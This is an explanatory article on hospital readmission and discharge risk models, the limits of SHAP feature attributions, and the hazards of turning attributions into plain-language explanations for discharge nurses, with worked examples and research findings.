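# Plain-language explanations of risk models for discharge nurses, and the danger of trusting them too much

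## Hospital discharge, risk scores and the explanations attached to them

Hospital discharge is the handover of a patient from the ward to home or another place of care. In large general samples, between one in eight and one in five patients return within 30 days. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, fines hospitals whose patients return too often. Hospitals therefore use risk models, which are statistical models that estimate the probability of an outcome, such as readmission within 30 days, from a patient's record. Other models estimate whether the patient will go home, to a rehabilitation centre or to a nursing facility. Software can attach reasons to a model's score, and it increasingly writes them out in a few plain sentences for the nurse who prepares the discharge. The dispute is over whether these explanations help the nurse decide better or only make the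 score easier to believe.

### What a discharge nurse decides

A discharge nurse is a nurse or nurse case manager who prepares a patient's departure and arranges the care that follows. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires hospitals to identify, early in the stay, patients who are likely to come to harm without proper planning. For each such patient, the hospital must evaluate which services the patient will need after discharge, whether those services are available and whether the patient can access them. A registered nurse, social worker or other qualified person must draw up the plan or supervise it.

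*Impact of Combined Interventions and Early Home Care Activation* (Azzellino, Vagnarelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a nurse case manager plans discharges at a public hospital in Abruzzo, Italy. The nurse takes on patients who score 11 or more on BRASS, a screening index for discharge problems. Two to three days before discharge, the nurse assesses how well the patient manages daily activities, checks the medication list for discrepancies, and finds out whether a relative can help and what care the patient will need at home. The nurse then sets up home care, ideally with a first contact within 24 hours of discharge, and brings in a social worker if the patient has too little family support or money. Two to three days after discharge, the nurse calls to ask whether the patient is stable, is taking the prescribed medicines and has understood the instructions.

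Whether the patient is ready to leave is a separate judgement. In *Effect of Implementing Discharge Readiness Assessment in Adult Medical-Surgical Units*, Weiss, Yakusheva and colleagues (2019) tested a form on which the nurse rates readiness from 0 to 10 in the last four hours of the stay. Its eight questions cover physical condition, knowledge of what to watch for, ability to cope at home and expected help. A score below 7 counts as low. The study included about 145,000 patients in 33 hospitals, each with one unit that used the form and another that carried on as before. No version of the form consistently reduced returns to hospital across the whole sample. On units with high initial readmission rates, readmissions fell by 1.8 percentage points when patients first rated their own readiness and the nurse read their answers.

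Another version required nurses to document an action for every low score. Average nurse ratings then rose from 8.14 to 8.60, and Weiss and colleagues suspect that some nurses rated patients higher to avoid the paperwork. Nurses could do the same if a risk model used their assessments and the hospital required them to do extra work based on its score.

### Where a risk score enters the work

A readmission score helps with some of these decisions more than others. It is little help in judging readiness, since a patient with heart failure and five admissions in the past year will have a high score on every day of her stay, including the day she is fit to leave. It can most directly change how the hospital allocates scarce resources, such as a case manager's time, early home visits, longer sessions on medicines and telephone calls.

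Adisa (2026), in *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction*, proposes flagging patients at discharge if their estimated probability of readmission reaches about 23%. Each flag would come with a chart of the main contributing factors and some suggestions in plain language. For a patient with many earlier admissions and a long medication list, the suggestions would be care management and a medication review. The design has not yet been piloted, and Adisa tested the model only on past records.

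Flagging a patient as high-risk helps only if the follow-up service works, and the evidence on those services is mixed. *Nurse-led medication management as a critical component of transitional care*, a 2024 review, lists two American studies in which calls within 48 to 72 hours were associated with fewer readmissions, and another in which weekly calls made no difference. In the Italian hospital, 6 of the 104 patients who received the full package were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 59 of the 96 who did not receive it. The patients were not randomly assigned, and other differences between the groups probably explain much of such a large gap.

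Timing also limits the score's usefulness. The liaison nurses interviewed for *Liaison nurse activities at hospital discharge* want planning to start at admission, but one reported that it starts "very often, unfortunately, on the day of departure". Adisa's model uses length of stay, which nobody knows for certain until the patient leaves. A score completed on the last day can still prompt a telephone call, but it comes late for arranging a nursing-home place. *Predicting Readmission Among High-Risk Discharged Patients Using a Machine Learning Model* therefore relied on data from early in the stay, and many of its strongest predictors were observations that nurses had recorded.

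### How well the models predict

The usual measure of a risk model is the area under the curve (AUC), which some studies call the c-statistic. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who came back to the hospital than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Adisa built models from 415,231 admissions in MIMIC-IV, a research database of anonymised records from one Boston hospital, where 18% of stays led to an unplanned return within 30 days. Each model used 26 input features, such as age or the number of admissions in the past year. The best model, built with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, reached an AUC of 0.696 on later admissions not used in training. This means that if one patient who returned were paired with one who did not, the model would give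 the returning patient the higher risk in about seven pairs out of ten. LACE, a simple score based on length of stay, urgency of admission, other illnesses and recent emergency visits, has an AUC of 0.60 to 0.68 in the work that Adisa cites, so the gain from the larger model is modest.

*Performance of Machine Learning Models in Predicting 30-Day General Medicine Readmissions* (Sharma, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on 5,371 patients of an Australian hospital and found little gain from machine learning. LACE scored 0.61, ordinary logistic regression 0.62 and the best machine-learning method 0.63. XGBoost, which did best in Boston, scored lowest at 0.55, perhaps because it was trained on far fewer patients.

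Published results vary widely around these values. *Incorporating clinical and demographic data into the Elixhauser Comorbidity Model* cites a review of 41 articles with AUCs from 0.52 to 0.90, averaging 0.74 for machine learning and 0.71 for regression. *Development and validation of dual-time-window readmission prediction models*, a Chinese study from 2026, reports an AUC near the upper end, 0.82, with plain logistic regression. The meta-analysis *Predicting 30-Day Readmission After Stroke* found only modest discrimination for stroke patients and attributed this to gaps in the models' inputs. A more complex algorithm cannot make up for information missing from the record, such as the fact that a patient's daughter has moved away.

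Models of discharge destination often do better. *Using phenotypic data from the Electronic Health Record (EHR) to predict discharge* reports an AUC of 0.875 for predicting the need for a post-acute facility, using information from the first 24 hours. But the percentage of correct predictions can make a model look better than it is. *Faster Discharge Planning Has Potential to Reduce Patient Stress*, a 2026 news release from NYU Langone, claims 88% accuracy in predicting who will need a skilled nursing facility. About 15% of the hospital's patients go to one, so always predicting "no" would be right for roughly 85% of them. In *Prediction Model for Discharge Destination in Older Patients After Hip Fracture Surgery*, a Dutch study, the model was right in 65% of cases, while always predicting rehabilitation would have been right in 59%.

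Most of these models are trained to predict where patients went, which depends on free beds and local habit as well as on need. *Standard-of-care vs. machine learning-recommended discharge destinations for geriatric surgical inpatients* used the recommendations of geriatric experts as its target instead. The model agreed with the experts in 82% of 169 cases, compared with 73% for the ward's actual decisions. However, it never ranked rehabilitation first, so a nurse who always followed its first choice would not have sent any of the nine patients for whom the experts chose rehabilitation there.

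### What a flag means

A hospital sets a threshold to turn scores into flags. Sensitivity is the share of returning patients whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of the others whom it leaves unflagged. Suppose that 15% of 1,000 patients return, and that the model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 70%.

| | Return within 30 days | Do not return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
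| Flagged | 90 | 255 | 345 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 595 | 655 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Of the 345 flagged patients, 90 (26%) return. About three in four flagged patients are not readmitted, because so many patients stay well that even a small share of them outnumbers the true cases. The model also misses 60 of the 150 who return. Adisa's figures are similar. Sensitivity is 64%, and 28% of flagged patients return, which implies that the model flags about four discharges in ten.

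A flag means that a patient has a higher risk of returning, not that the patient will return. If the score for each of the 345 flagged patients was 26%, about 90 would be expected to return, and 90 did. The group's risk is almost three times that of the unflagged patients (9%). A nurse who reads each flag as a forecast of return may wrongly conclude that the model is usually wrong, because three in four flagged patients do not come back.

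A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that a predicted 26% means about 26 in 100. A good AUC does not guarantee this. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, depends partly on calibration, and lower is better. Giving every patient in Adisa's test set the average risk of 18% would score about 0.148. The XGBoost model ranked patients best but scored 0.217, which is worse. LightGBM, a similar method, scored 0.146 with a slightly lower AUC of 0.689. A hospital that wants to show nurses a percentage has reason to check calibration before checking how well the model ranks patients.

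### Reasons for a score, and reliance on them

In an invented example, an 81-year-old woman is leaving the ward after pneumonia. She has had three admissions in the past year and takes eleven medicines. The model's average prediction, called the baseline, is 18%, and its prediction for her is 33%. An attribution is the amount by which one feature moved her score away from the baseline. Hers might be 10 percentage points for the admissions, 4 for the medicines and 1 for the length of stay. The most widely used method for computing attributions is SHAP, which adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players.

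A narrative is a short text that states the prediction and its reasons in ordinary or clinical language. One patient's narrative might read, "Her risk of returning to hospital is above average, mainly because she was admitted three times in the past year. The number of medicines she takes adds to the risk." This text is faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what drove the model's output.

An explanation is plausible if it sounds convincing to its reader, whether or not it is faithful to the model. Adisa gives an example, apparently by accident, in which a patient flagged for raised creatinine, a blood sign of poor kidney function, would get a suggestion to see a kidney specialist. A ward nurse would find that sensible, but the current model could not have flagged anyone for creatinine because its 26 features include no laboratory values. Those are planned for a later version.

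The remaining terms describe how the nurse responds to the model. Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong. Suppose a patient's record is missing two earlier admissions to another hospital, so the score comes out too low. A nurse who cancels the follow-up call because of that score is over-relying on the model. The case is realistic, since Sharma and colleagues cite research suggesting that 15 to 20% of patients may go to a different hospital when they return. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The nurse would do this by keeping the call after hearing of the missing admissions, and by acting on a correct flag for another patient. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's output and stop checking other evidence, as when a nurse sees a low score and no longer asks who will be at home with the patient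 that evening.

A nurse at the bedside can detect a false or missing input, or a circumstance that the model cannot take into account. If a patient with an estimated 26% risk stays well, that does not prove the estimate wrong.

### Two hopes and a fear

Adisa argues that explanations can help the nurse act on the right cause of a patient's risk. Two patients may both have a score of 33%, one because of a confused medication list and the other because of repeated admissions for heart failure, and they need different things. Adisa calls a history of admissions directly actionable through outreach and remote follow-up. But the nurse cannot change past admissions, which are by far the strongest feature in the model, and the feature's attribution does not show why the patient was admitted each time.

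Care that lowers a patient's risk can also be associated with higher risk in the data. In the main analysis by Azzellino and colleagues, patients who received home care within 24 hours had about three and a half times the odds of readmission, possibly because the frailest patients received it first. A model trained on such records might treat early home care as a reason for high risk, and a nurse who mistook that reason for a cause might cancel the visit.

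The other hope is that explanations will help nurses spot the model's errors. NYU Langone reports that the most predictive terms in its doctors' admission notes were "nursing home" and "SAR", short for subacute rehabilitation. A nurse who saw those terms behind a high score could ask whether the score added anything to what the admitting doctor had already written. The hospital also had nurse case managers read the AI-written summaries without seeing the prediction. They were 13.5 times more likely to flag a patient for skilled nursing care when the model's score was high. But the nurses and the model used the same summaries, so if a summary had left out a fall or a relative willing to help, both could have made the same mistake.

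Explanations may persuade nurses without helping them judge whether a score is right. Software can write a fluent explanation for a wrong score as easily as for a right one. For the patient with the missing admissions, it might accurately report that the model rated her risk as low because her record shows no hospital stays in the past year. A nurse who has heard about the other hospital will see the error, but one who hasn't will probably be reassured.

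## What a feature attribution says about a patient, and what it does not

SHAP is based on a formula from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. The formula divides a payoff among players. In a risk model, the players are one patient's features, and the payoff is the difference between the patient's score and the baseline. Because the formula only divides up a score, a nurse who reads the result as a statement about the patient's illness or care can go wrong in several ways.

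### The formula, worked for one patient

A hypothetical patient has had three admissions in the past year (A), takes twelve medicines (B) and lives alone (C). The model uses only these three features. It predicts a 30% risk of readmission for her, against an average of 12% for all patients, and the attribution method divides the difference of 18 percentage points among the features. This first requires the model's expected prediction for every case in which only some of her features are known.

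| Features filled in | Expected risk |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| A | 20% |
| B | 15% |
| C | 13% |
| A and B | 25% |
| A and C | 22% |
| B and C | 16% |
| A, B and C | 30% |

If the features are filled in one at a time and each is credited with the rise it brings, the credit depends on the order. Medicines add 3 points if they come first (from 12% to 15%) and 8 points if they come after the other two (from 22% to 30%). Shapley's solution was to average each feature's credit over every possible order.

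| Order | Admissions (A) | Medicines (B) | Living alone (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| A, C, B | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| B, C, A | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 10.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The three attributions sum to 18, because in every order the steps lead from 12% to 30%. In symbols, the attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

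Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. v(S) is the expected prediction with only the features in S filled in, and the last bracket is the rise in that prediction when i is added to S. The first bracket is the weight given to that rise, which is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For medicines, the sum is 3 × 1/3 + 5 × 1/6 + 3 × 1/6 + 8 × 1/3 = 5.0.

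Exact calculation takes much more computation as the number of features grows. Three features have eight partial descriptions, but the 26 features of Adisa's readmission model have about 67 million. Software therefore samples some of these descriptions or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

Much of the formula's standing comes from a proof that it is the only rule for dividing the whole payoff that meets three conditions. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) sets them out. Two features that always add the same amount must receive the same share. A feature that never adds anything must receive zero. If one game is the sum of two others, each feature's share in it must equal the sum of its shares in the other two. The last condition, additivity, is the contested one. Kumar and colleagues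 cite two game theorists who call it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

A feature attribution can be uninformative. For example, if a model multiplies its features together, and the features are independent with an average of zero, every feature receives an equal share of the output, even if one is far larger than the rest.

### What the 5.0 points for medicines do not mean

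The "+5.0" beside the twelve medicines comes from comparing descriptions of the patient that include the number twelve with descriptions that omit it. A nurse may conclude that stopping the medicines would lower the patient's risk by 5 points, but the calculation doesn't estimate the effect of stopping them. The patient may take twelve medicines because she has heart failure and diabetes, and without them she might be back in the hospital within days.

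When the software hides the medicine count, the score falls by 8 points, from 30% to 22%, the expected risk given her admissions and living situation. The attribution for medicines is only 5.0 points because it averages that drop with the smaller changes that occur when the features are added in other orders. Hiding only her admissions would lower the score by 14 points, and hiding only the fact that she lives alone would lower it by 5. The three drops add up to 27 points, more than the 18 there are to explain, because the features reinforce one another in this model.

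The 2.5 points for living alone also don't show that living alone causes readmission. People who live alone may be older or frailer on average, which would make the feature useful for prediction even if company at home made no difference. The nurse still has good reason to ask who will help this patient in the evenings, but that reason comes from her knowledge of discharge and would be just as good if the attribution were zero.

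The sign of an attribution can also mislead. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, the model's output is 2 − (x − 1)², and x averages 0 across the population. A person with x = 1 gets the highest possible output, 2, and the attribution of x is +2. Because the attribution is positive and x is above average, the person might expect a higher x to raise the output, but any change from 1 lowers it. To find out what the model would predict with six medicines instead of twelve, someone has to run it with six.

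### Two ways of hiding a feature

The expected risks in the first table depend on how the software replaces the values it hides. Suppose it hides whether the patient lives alone. The conditional method averages the predicted risk over real patients who also have three admissions and twelve medicines. The interventional method keeps her admissions and medicines and inserts the living situations of patients drawn from the whole population.

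The interventional and conditional methods can disagree about whether a feature matters at all. If the model ignores living situation, the interventional method gives it zero credit. The conditional method may still give it some, because living alone is correlated with features the model does use. Some researchers welcome this because it can help detect when a model uses a stand-in for a forbidden feature, such as postcode for race. Others find it absurd to credit a feature the model never uses.

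Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the conditional and interventional methods a catch-22. The conditional method requires a second model of how the features depend on one another, and that model's errors enter the explanation. The interventional method creates patients who could not exist, such as someone who takes a long list of heart medicines but has no heart disease. The risk model was not trained on such cases, so its predictions for them are arbitrary, but they still affect the explanation of a real patient's score. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which Slack and colleagues deliberately exploited this weakness. They built models that made discriminatory predictions for realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones, and the SHAP explanations made the models look fair.

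### Features that overlap

Hospital records often hold the same fact in several forms. If a feature is worth 8 points and someone enters it twice, the conditional method gives each copy 4. The model's predictions stay the same, but a chart of the main reasons now shows two modest ones instead of one large one.

Two copies of a feature each get exactly half of its original attribution only if the feature does not interact with others. The invented patient's features do interact. Without living situation, her prediction is 25%, which is 13 points above the baseline, with 9 points attributed to admissions and 4 to medicines. If the record also counts past discharges, which for these patients always equal the number of admissions, the formula that Kumar and colleagues derive for duplicated features gives admissions, discharges and medicines 4.33 points each. Admissions had more than twice as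 many points as medicines and now have the same number, although neither the patient nor her score has changed.

Real features are seldom exact duplicates, but length of stay, number of diagnoses and number of medicines all rise with severity of illness, so attributions split the effect of severity among them. One remedy is to calculate a single attribution for a group of features, such as "past hospital use", though someone has to decide which features belong together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed.

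### The baseline, and what changes after retraining

In a model that adds up independent features, a feature's attribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. If each medicine adds half a point and the average patient takes five, a patient who takes twelve has an attribution of 0.5 × (12 − 5) = +3.5 points. If the software instead takes its average from a geriatric ward where patients typically take fourteen, the attribution is 0.5 × (12 − 14) = −1 point. The nurse would see the same twelve medicines described as a risk factor in the first case and as protective in the second.

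An attribution therefore explains why a patient's score is 30% rather than the hospital average of 12%. Kumar and colleagues point out that people usually ask for an explanation when something differs from what they expected, and that nobody may have expected the average. On a ward where the typical score is 28%, a nurse may want to know why this patient scores slightly higher than her neighbours. An explanation of the 18-point difference from the hospital average does not tell the nurse that.

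Retraining a model can change which features get credit for a patient's score, even if the score hardly changes. *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction* (Brown, Marostica and colleagues, 2026) describes models that predict at emergency triage whether a patient will need admission, built using more than 800,000 visits to three Mayo Clinic hospitals. It cautions that credit may shift between two correlated features from one patient to another or from one version of the model to the next. A nurse could see "many medicines" at the top of a patient's list one month and "many diagnoses" the next, even though the patient's record has not changed. *Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Prediction of Post-TIPS Outcomes* (Barrancotto, Di Cola and colleagues, 2026), a review of models for patients receiving a liver shunt, adds that the ranking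 of features may change when a model moves to another hospital.

### Why many attributions are not in percentage points

Many risk models add contributions in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 20% risk corresponds to odds of 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Because they can take any value, positive or negative, a model can keep adding contributions and its predicted risk will still stay between 0% and 100%. Logistic regression works this way, and so does XGBoost when it predicts a yes-or-no outcome. For such models, the standard SHAP software returns attributions in log-odds unless the user selects another scale.

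A log-odds attribution has no fixed equivalent in percentage points. Suppose medicines contribute +0.3, and all the contributions together raise a patient's risk from 12% to 30%. The 0.3 adds 3.5 points if it is counted first (from 12% to about 15.5%) and 6 points if it is counted last (from about 24% to 30%). For a patient already at 98%, it would add about half a point. Software that explains the probability itself avoids this problem, though its attributions will differ from converted ones. A sentence such as "her medicines add 5 percentage points" is correct only if someone has checked which scale the number came from.

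The baseline also depends on whether risks are averaged as probabilities or as log-odds. If one patient has a risk of 2% and another 22%, their average risk is 12%, but the average of their log-odds converts back to about 7%. Describing that 7% as "the average patient's risk" would be wrong.

Correcting a model's percentages can also create a mismatch between the score and its attributions. The best model that Brown and colleagues tested predicted too many admissions, so they fitted a correction that multiplies the log-odds by about 1.10 and subtracts 0.74. One of their example patients had a predicted probability of 85%, which this correction lowers to about 77%. If a hospital showed the corrected 77% beside attributions computed from the uncorrected model, the attributions would no longer add up to the score.

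### A diabetic readmission model

In *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction*, Patro, Subhadarsani and Badam (2026) trained a model on American hospital records from 1999 to 2008 to predict 30-day readmission among patients with diabetes. Past hospital use dominated the attributions. The leading features were a "heavy utilizer score", the number of admissions in the preceding year and the number of emergency visits, followed by age, length of stay and primary diagnosis.

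The heavy utilizer score is the number of past admissions multiplied by the number of diagnoses, and the model also uses both counts directly. A patient with seven admissions and five diagnoses scores 35. Her explanation chart can therefore present the same seven admissions as two separate reasons. If software hid only the score by substituting another patient's value, it might run the model on a patient with seven admissions, five diagnoses and a heavy utilizer score of 0, which cannot occur.

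Taking few medicines appears protective. The attribution for the number of medicines changes from negative to positive at about twelve or thirteen. The average patient in these records took sixteen, so the change comes not far below the average, roughly as expected when attributions are measured against a baseline. A negative attribution for eight medicines means that the model predicts a lower risk for a patient taking eight than for the usual mix of patients. Patients with short lists are probably less ill to begin with, and cutting a sick patient's list to eight would not make her as healthy as they are.

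As with Adisa's model, a discharge nurse can change almost none of the leading features. She has some influence over length of stay, for instance by arranging home care sooner, but the model associates short stays with low risk probably mostly because healthier patients leave earlier. Sending a patient home a day early to lower the predicted risk would make no sense. For a patient with a predicted risk of 62%, Patro and colleagues list past admissions, the heavy utilizer score and two diagnosis codes as the main reasons. These can help the nurse decide who gets a follow-up call, but they offer little guidance on what to say during it.

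Two of the fifteen highest-ranked features, bert_dim_15 and bert_dim_29, are components of a numerical summary of the clinical notes, and a nurse cannot tell what either refers to. A program wrote these notes from each patient's diagnosis, glucose status and medicines, so the two components may mostly repeat what the structured record already held. This casts doubt on Patro and colleagues' conclusion that the components' high rank confirms that the notes add information missing from the record.

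Patro and colleagues also reviewed 50 readmissions that the model missed and 50 false alarms. The missed patients often had unstable housing or no transport, which seldom appear in the notes and records. An attribution cannot show a reason absent from the model's inputs. Many of the false alarms were for patients with heavy past use whose follow-up care was already well organised, and a nurse who had arranged that care would know about it.

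### Asthma as a sign of low risk

The best-known warning about such reasons came in the 1990s, two decades before SHAP. American researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat those at low risk as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, and according to one of them, a history of asthma lowered the risk of death.

The pattern in the data was real. Doctors considered patients with both asthma and pneumonia to be in danger and often sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that trusted the prediction and sent them home would have withheld the care that kept them alive. The most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients because they could not tell what similar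 patterns the network had learned. Caruana and colleagues retold the story in 2015 in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, where they proposed models whose every component doctors can inspect and, if necessary, remove.

SHAP would presumably have given asthma a negative attribution in such a model. That explanation would have been faithful to the model, but dangerous if anyone took it as a medical fact. The doctors recognised the problem because they knew how hospitals treat asthma. Early home care in the Italian study described earlier may be the reverse case, associated with more readmissions because the frailest patients receive it.

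### What an attribution cannot reveal about the model

The asthma case concerns the gap between a model and the world. Some critics question whether attributions even describe the model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who has only the attributions and wants to know how the model would respond to a small change in one feature, such as whether one more medicine would raise or lower the score. Someone who guesses by tossing a coin is right half the time when the score would rise and half the time when it would fall, so the two success rates sum to 1.

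Their theorem covers SHAP and every other method whose attributions sum to the difference between the model's prediction and the baseline, and which treats each feature on its own when the features act separately. Under the theorem's assumptions, no way of reading the attributions can guarantee two success rates that sum to more than 1, and guessing already achieves a sum of 1.

The proof constructs two models. Near the patient, one model's output rises with the feature and the other's falls. Far from the patient, where only other members of the baseline population lie, the models can take whatever shapes give the feature the same attribution in both. A reader therefore can't tell from the attribution which model produced the score.

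The guarantee fails in the worst case, but the method may still work in ordinary cases. The theorem applies to sufficiently flexible models, such as neural networks, and not to linear models, whose behaviour attributions recover correctly. But Bilodeau and colleagues also examined a family of curves too simple for the main theorem. When they drew the curve at random, the attribution had the wrong sign in more than a quarter of cases.

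They then trained neural networks on five standard data tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of shellfish, and on three collections of images. They compared what the attributions implied with what the networks did when a feature changed. SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on the tables. None of the data came from hospitals, and none of the models were boosted trees, which are common in readmission work, so the size of the problem for readmission models is unknown.

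They propose testing the model directly. To learn whether it responds to the medicine count, one changes the count, keeps everything else the same and reads the new score. In one of their examples, about 20,000 such queries detect with over 90% sensitivity whether any of ten features matters. Patro and colleagues report that their XGBoost model scores a patient in less than a tenth of a millisecond, so 20,000 queries would take about two seconds, although the mathematical guarantee assumes a smoother model than one built from trees. These queries would show only how the score changes, and it would take clinical trials to learn what happens to the patient when a doctor stops a medicine.

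### Credit for a feature that makes no difference

Other critics use a definition from logic, in which a feature is relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of features that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), by Huang and Marques-Silva, shows that exact Shapley values can give a relevant feature a score of zero and an irrelevant one a positive score, even for the same prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings occur in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. Because these Shapley values are exact, better approximation would not fix the problem.

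*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with only two features, which is adapted here to a hospital, with the numbers rescaled to look like risks. The model gives a score of 20% to patients who have had a recent operation, whether or not they live alone. It gives patients with no recent operation 25% if they live alone and 5% if they do not. All four combinations are equally common, so the baseline is 17.5%.

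For a patient who has had an operation and lives alone, filling in the operation first raises the expected risk from 17.5% to 20%, while filling it in second lowers it from 22.5% to 20%. These changes cancel, so the operation's attribution is zero. Living alone adds 5 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its attribution is +2.5 points. An explanation would give living alone as the only reason for her slightly raised score. But the model ignores living situation for patients who have had an operation, so her score would stay at 20% if her sister moved in, and only a change in the operation feature could alter it.

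The critics have softened the conclusion they draw from such cases. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the use of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed", along with every tool that rests on it. In *The Explanation Game* (2025), Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé argued that Shapley values could still be used if their payoff changed. Their group now blames the use of expected predictions as the payoff and proposes one that depends on whether a set of features guarantees the prediction. For a risk score on a continuous scale from 0% to 100%, someone must then choose how large a change counts as a different prediction, and the resulting attributions may depend on that choice.

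### What defenders reply, and what mathematics leaves open

One reply is that the critics judge attributions by a purpose they were never meant to serve. In the example of the operation, the 2.5 points follow correctly from Shapley's rule for dividing the distance from the average, and living alone does raise the expected score when nothing else is known about the patient. This reply defends the arithmetic, but it is less help to a hospital that shows a nurse the number as the reason for a score.

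Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, and two colleagues addressed the dispute about hidden features in a 2020 paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They argue that neither way of filling in the hidden values is right in general. Someone checking how a model works needs the interventional method, while someone looking for relationships in the data may prefer the conditional one. A discharge nurse might reasonably want either, so she would need to be told which one she had.

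Clinical users of feature attributions tend to accept their limits but defend their use. Brown and colleagues state that SHAP values are not causal and that clinicians may over-interpret them, but hold that this does not invalidate SHAP as a way to evaluate a model openly. Barrancotto and colleagues note that SHAP can expose data leakage, in which a model uses information that would not be available at the time of the prediction. This is a strong argument for giving attributions to the people who build and inspect models. An analyst who finds a strange feature at the top of the list can test it, so the attribution is useful even if its exact size means little, but a nurse whose patient is leaving at noon has no way to run that test.

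A mathematical proof can establish that a conclusion does not follow from an attribution. For instance, a counterexample with two features is enough to show that a model may use a feature even when its attribution is zero, and successful use of attributions cannot overturn that result. But the counterexample shows only that this can happen. To find out how often it happens in its own model, a hospital can change inputs and compare the new scores with what the attributions suggested. Finding out whether nurses draw the wrong conclusions, from a chart or from a text based on the same numbers, requires studies of nurses. Brown and colleagues propose SHAP charts as a "head-up display" for clinicians, but acknowledge that they have not yet tested the idea with any clinicians.

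## Writing attributions up as text, and tests of whether the text matches them

The patient in the worked example has an estimated readmission risk of 30%, against an average of 12%. Her three admissions in the past year account for 10.5 percentage points of the 18-point difference, her twelve medicines for 5.0 and living alone for 2.5. Someone has to decide which features to mention, what to call them and how to order them, and software then turns these numbers into a few sentences for a nurse. A mistake at any of these steps can make the explanation false even when the attributions are correct.

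### From numbers to sentences

A model with 26 features produces 26 attributions for every patient, more than a nurse has time to read. Many systems keep only the three or four largest, whether positive or negative. For the example patient, the two largest cover 15.5 of the 18 points, or 86%. In a bigger model the remainder can be substantial, since twenty features worth half a point each total 10 points. A text that lists only the top four should therefore state how much the rest contribute.

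Some features make sense only in combination. In the credit model behind *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), renting a home and owning one are separate inputs, and one borrower's table lists both as raising the risk. A text that repeated both would confuse its reader. A harder case is the model in *NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026), which predicts which patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. Thirty-two of its inputs are numbers that summarise the medical codes in a patient's record, and none of them means anything by itself. The researchers merged them into one entry, which shortens the list, but nobody can put what that entry means into words.

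The software then replaces database entries with clinical terms, so that "num_meds = 12" becomes "takes twelve medicines". Yes-or-no entries need particular care. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' data, 1 meant that a patient had received a drug and 0 meant they had not. Although the researchers explained this in their instructions to a small language model, it sometimes wrote that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two drugs that support the heart, when both entries were 0. Converting the entry to "did not receive dobutamine" before passing it to the language model would remove one source of such mistakes.

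Words like "many" and "high" require a comparison value, which should be the baseline of the attributions. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, instead gave the language model the averages of the applicants a predictive model had accepted, as the comparison for those it had turned down for a loan or a job opportunity. This comparison may be more useful to a rejected applicant, but the attributions still measure distance from a different average.

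The order of the features and the sign of each attribution should be settled before any writing begins. Features are usually listed by the size of their attributions, ignoring the sign. The sign depends on which outcome the model predicts, because a feature that adds 5 percentage points to the probability of readmission takes 5 off the probability of staying out of hospital. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, avoided confusion by giving the language model attributions for one outcome only and telling it to describe every effect in relation to that outcome.

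### Templates and language models

A template is a set of fixed sentences with gaps for the numbers. For the example patient, it might print, "Three admissions in the past year raise the estimate by 10.5 percentage points. Twelve medicines raise it by 5.0." Every figure comes from the table, and the text can include only reasons that someone wrote into the template. The result is monotonous, and someone has to write wording for each feature.

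Templates can also be wrong. A template that prints "a high number of medicines" whenever the medicine count has a positive attribution will print it for a patient taking four medicines if the model adds risk for that number. But the mistake recurs in every such case, and one correction removes it everywhere. A language model may make a mistake in one text out of thirty, and a different mistake the next time. A hospital that read ten sample texts before launch would then have about a 70% chance of seeing no mistakes.

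The prompt for a language model contains the table, a description of the features, an explanation of SHAP and rules for the text. The model can vary its sentences, adapt the level of detail and connect the reasons. For example, it might write that a woman has been in hospital three times and is now going home alone with twelve medicines to manage. This is easier to remember than a list, but it also suggests that living alone makes the medicines harder to manage, which the attributions do not show.

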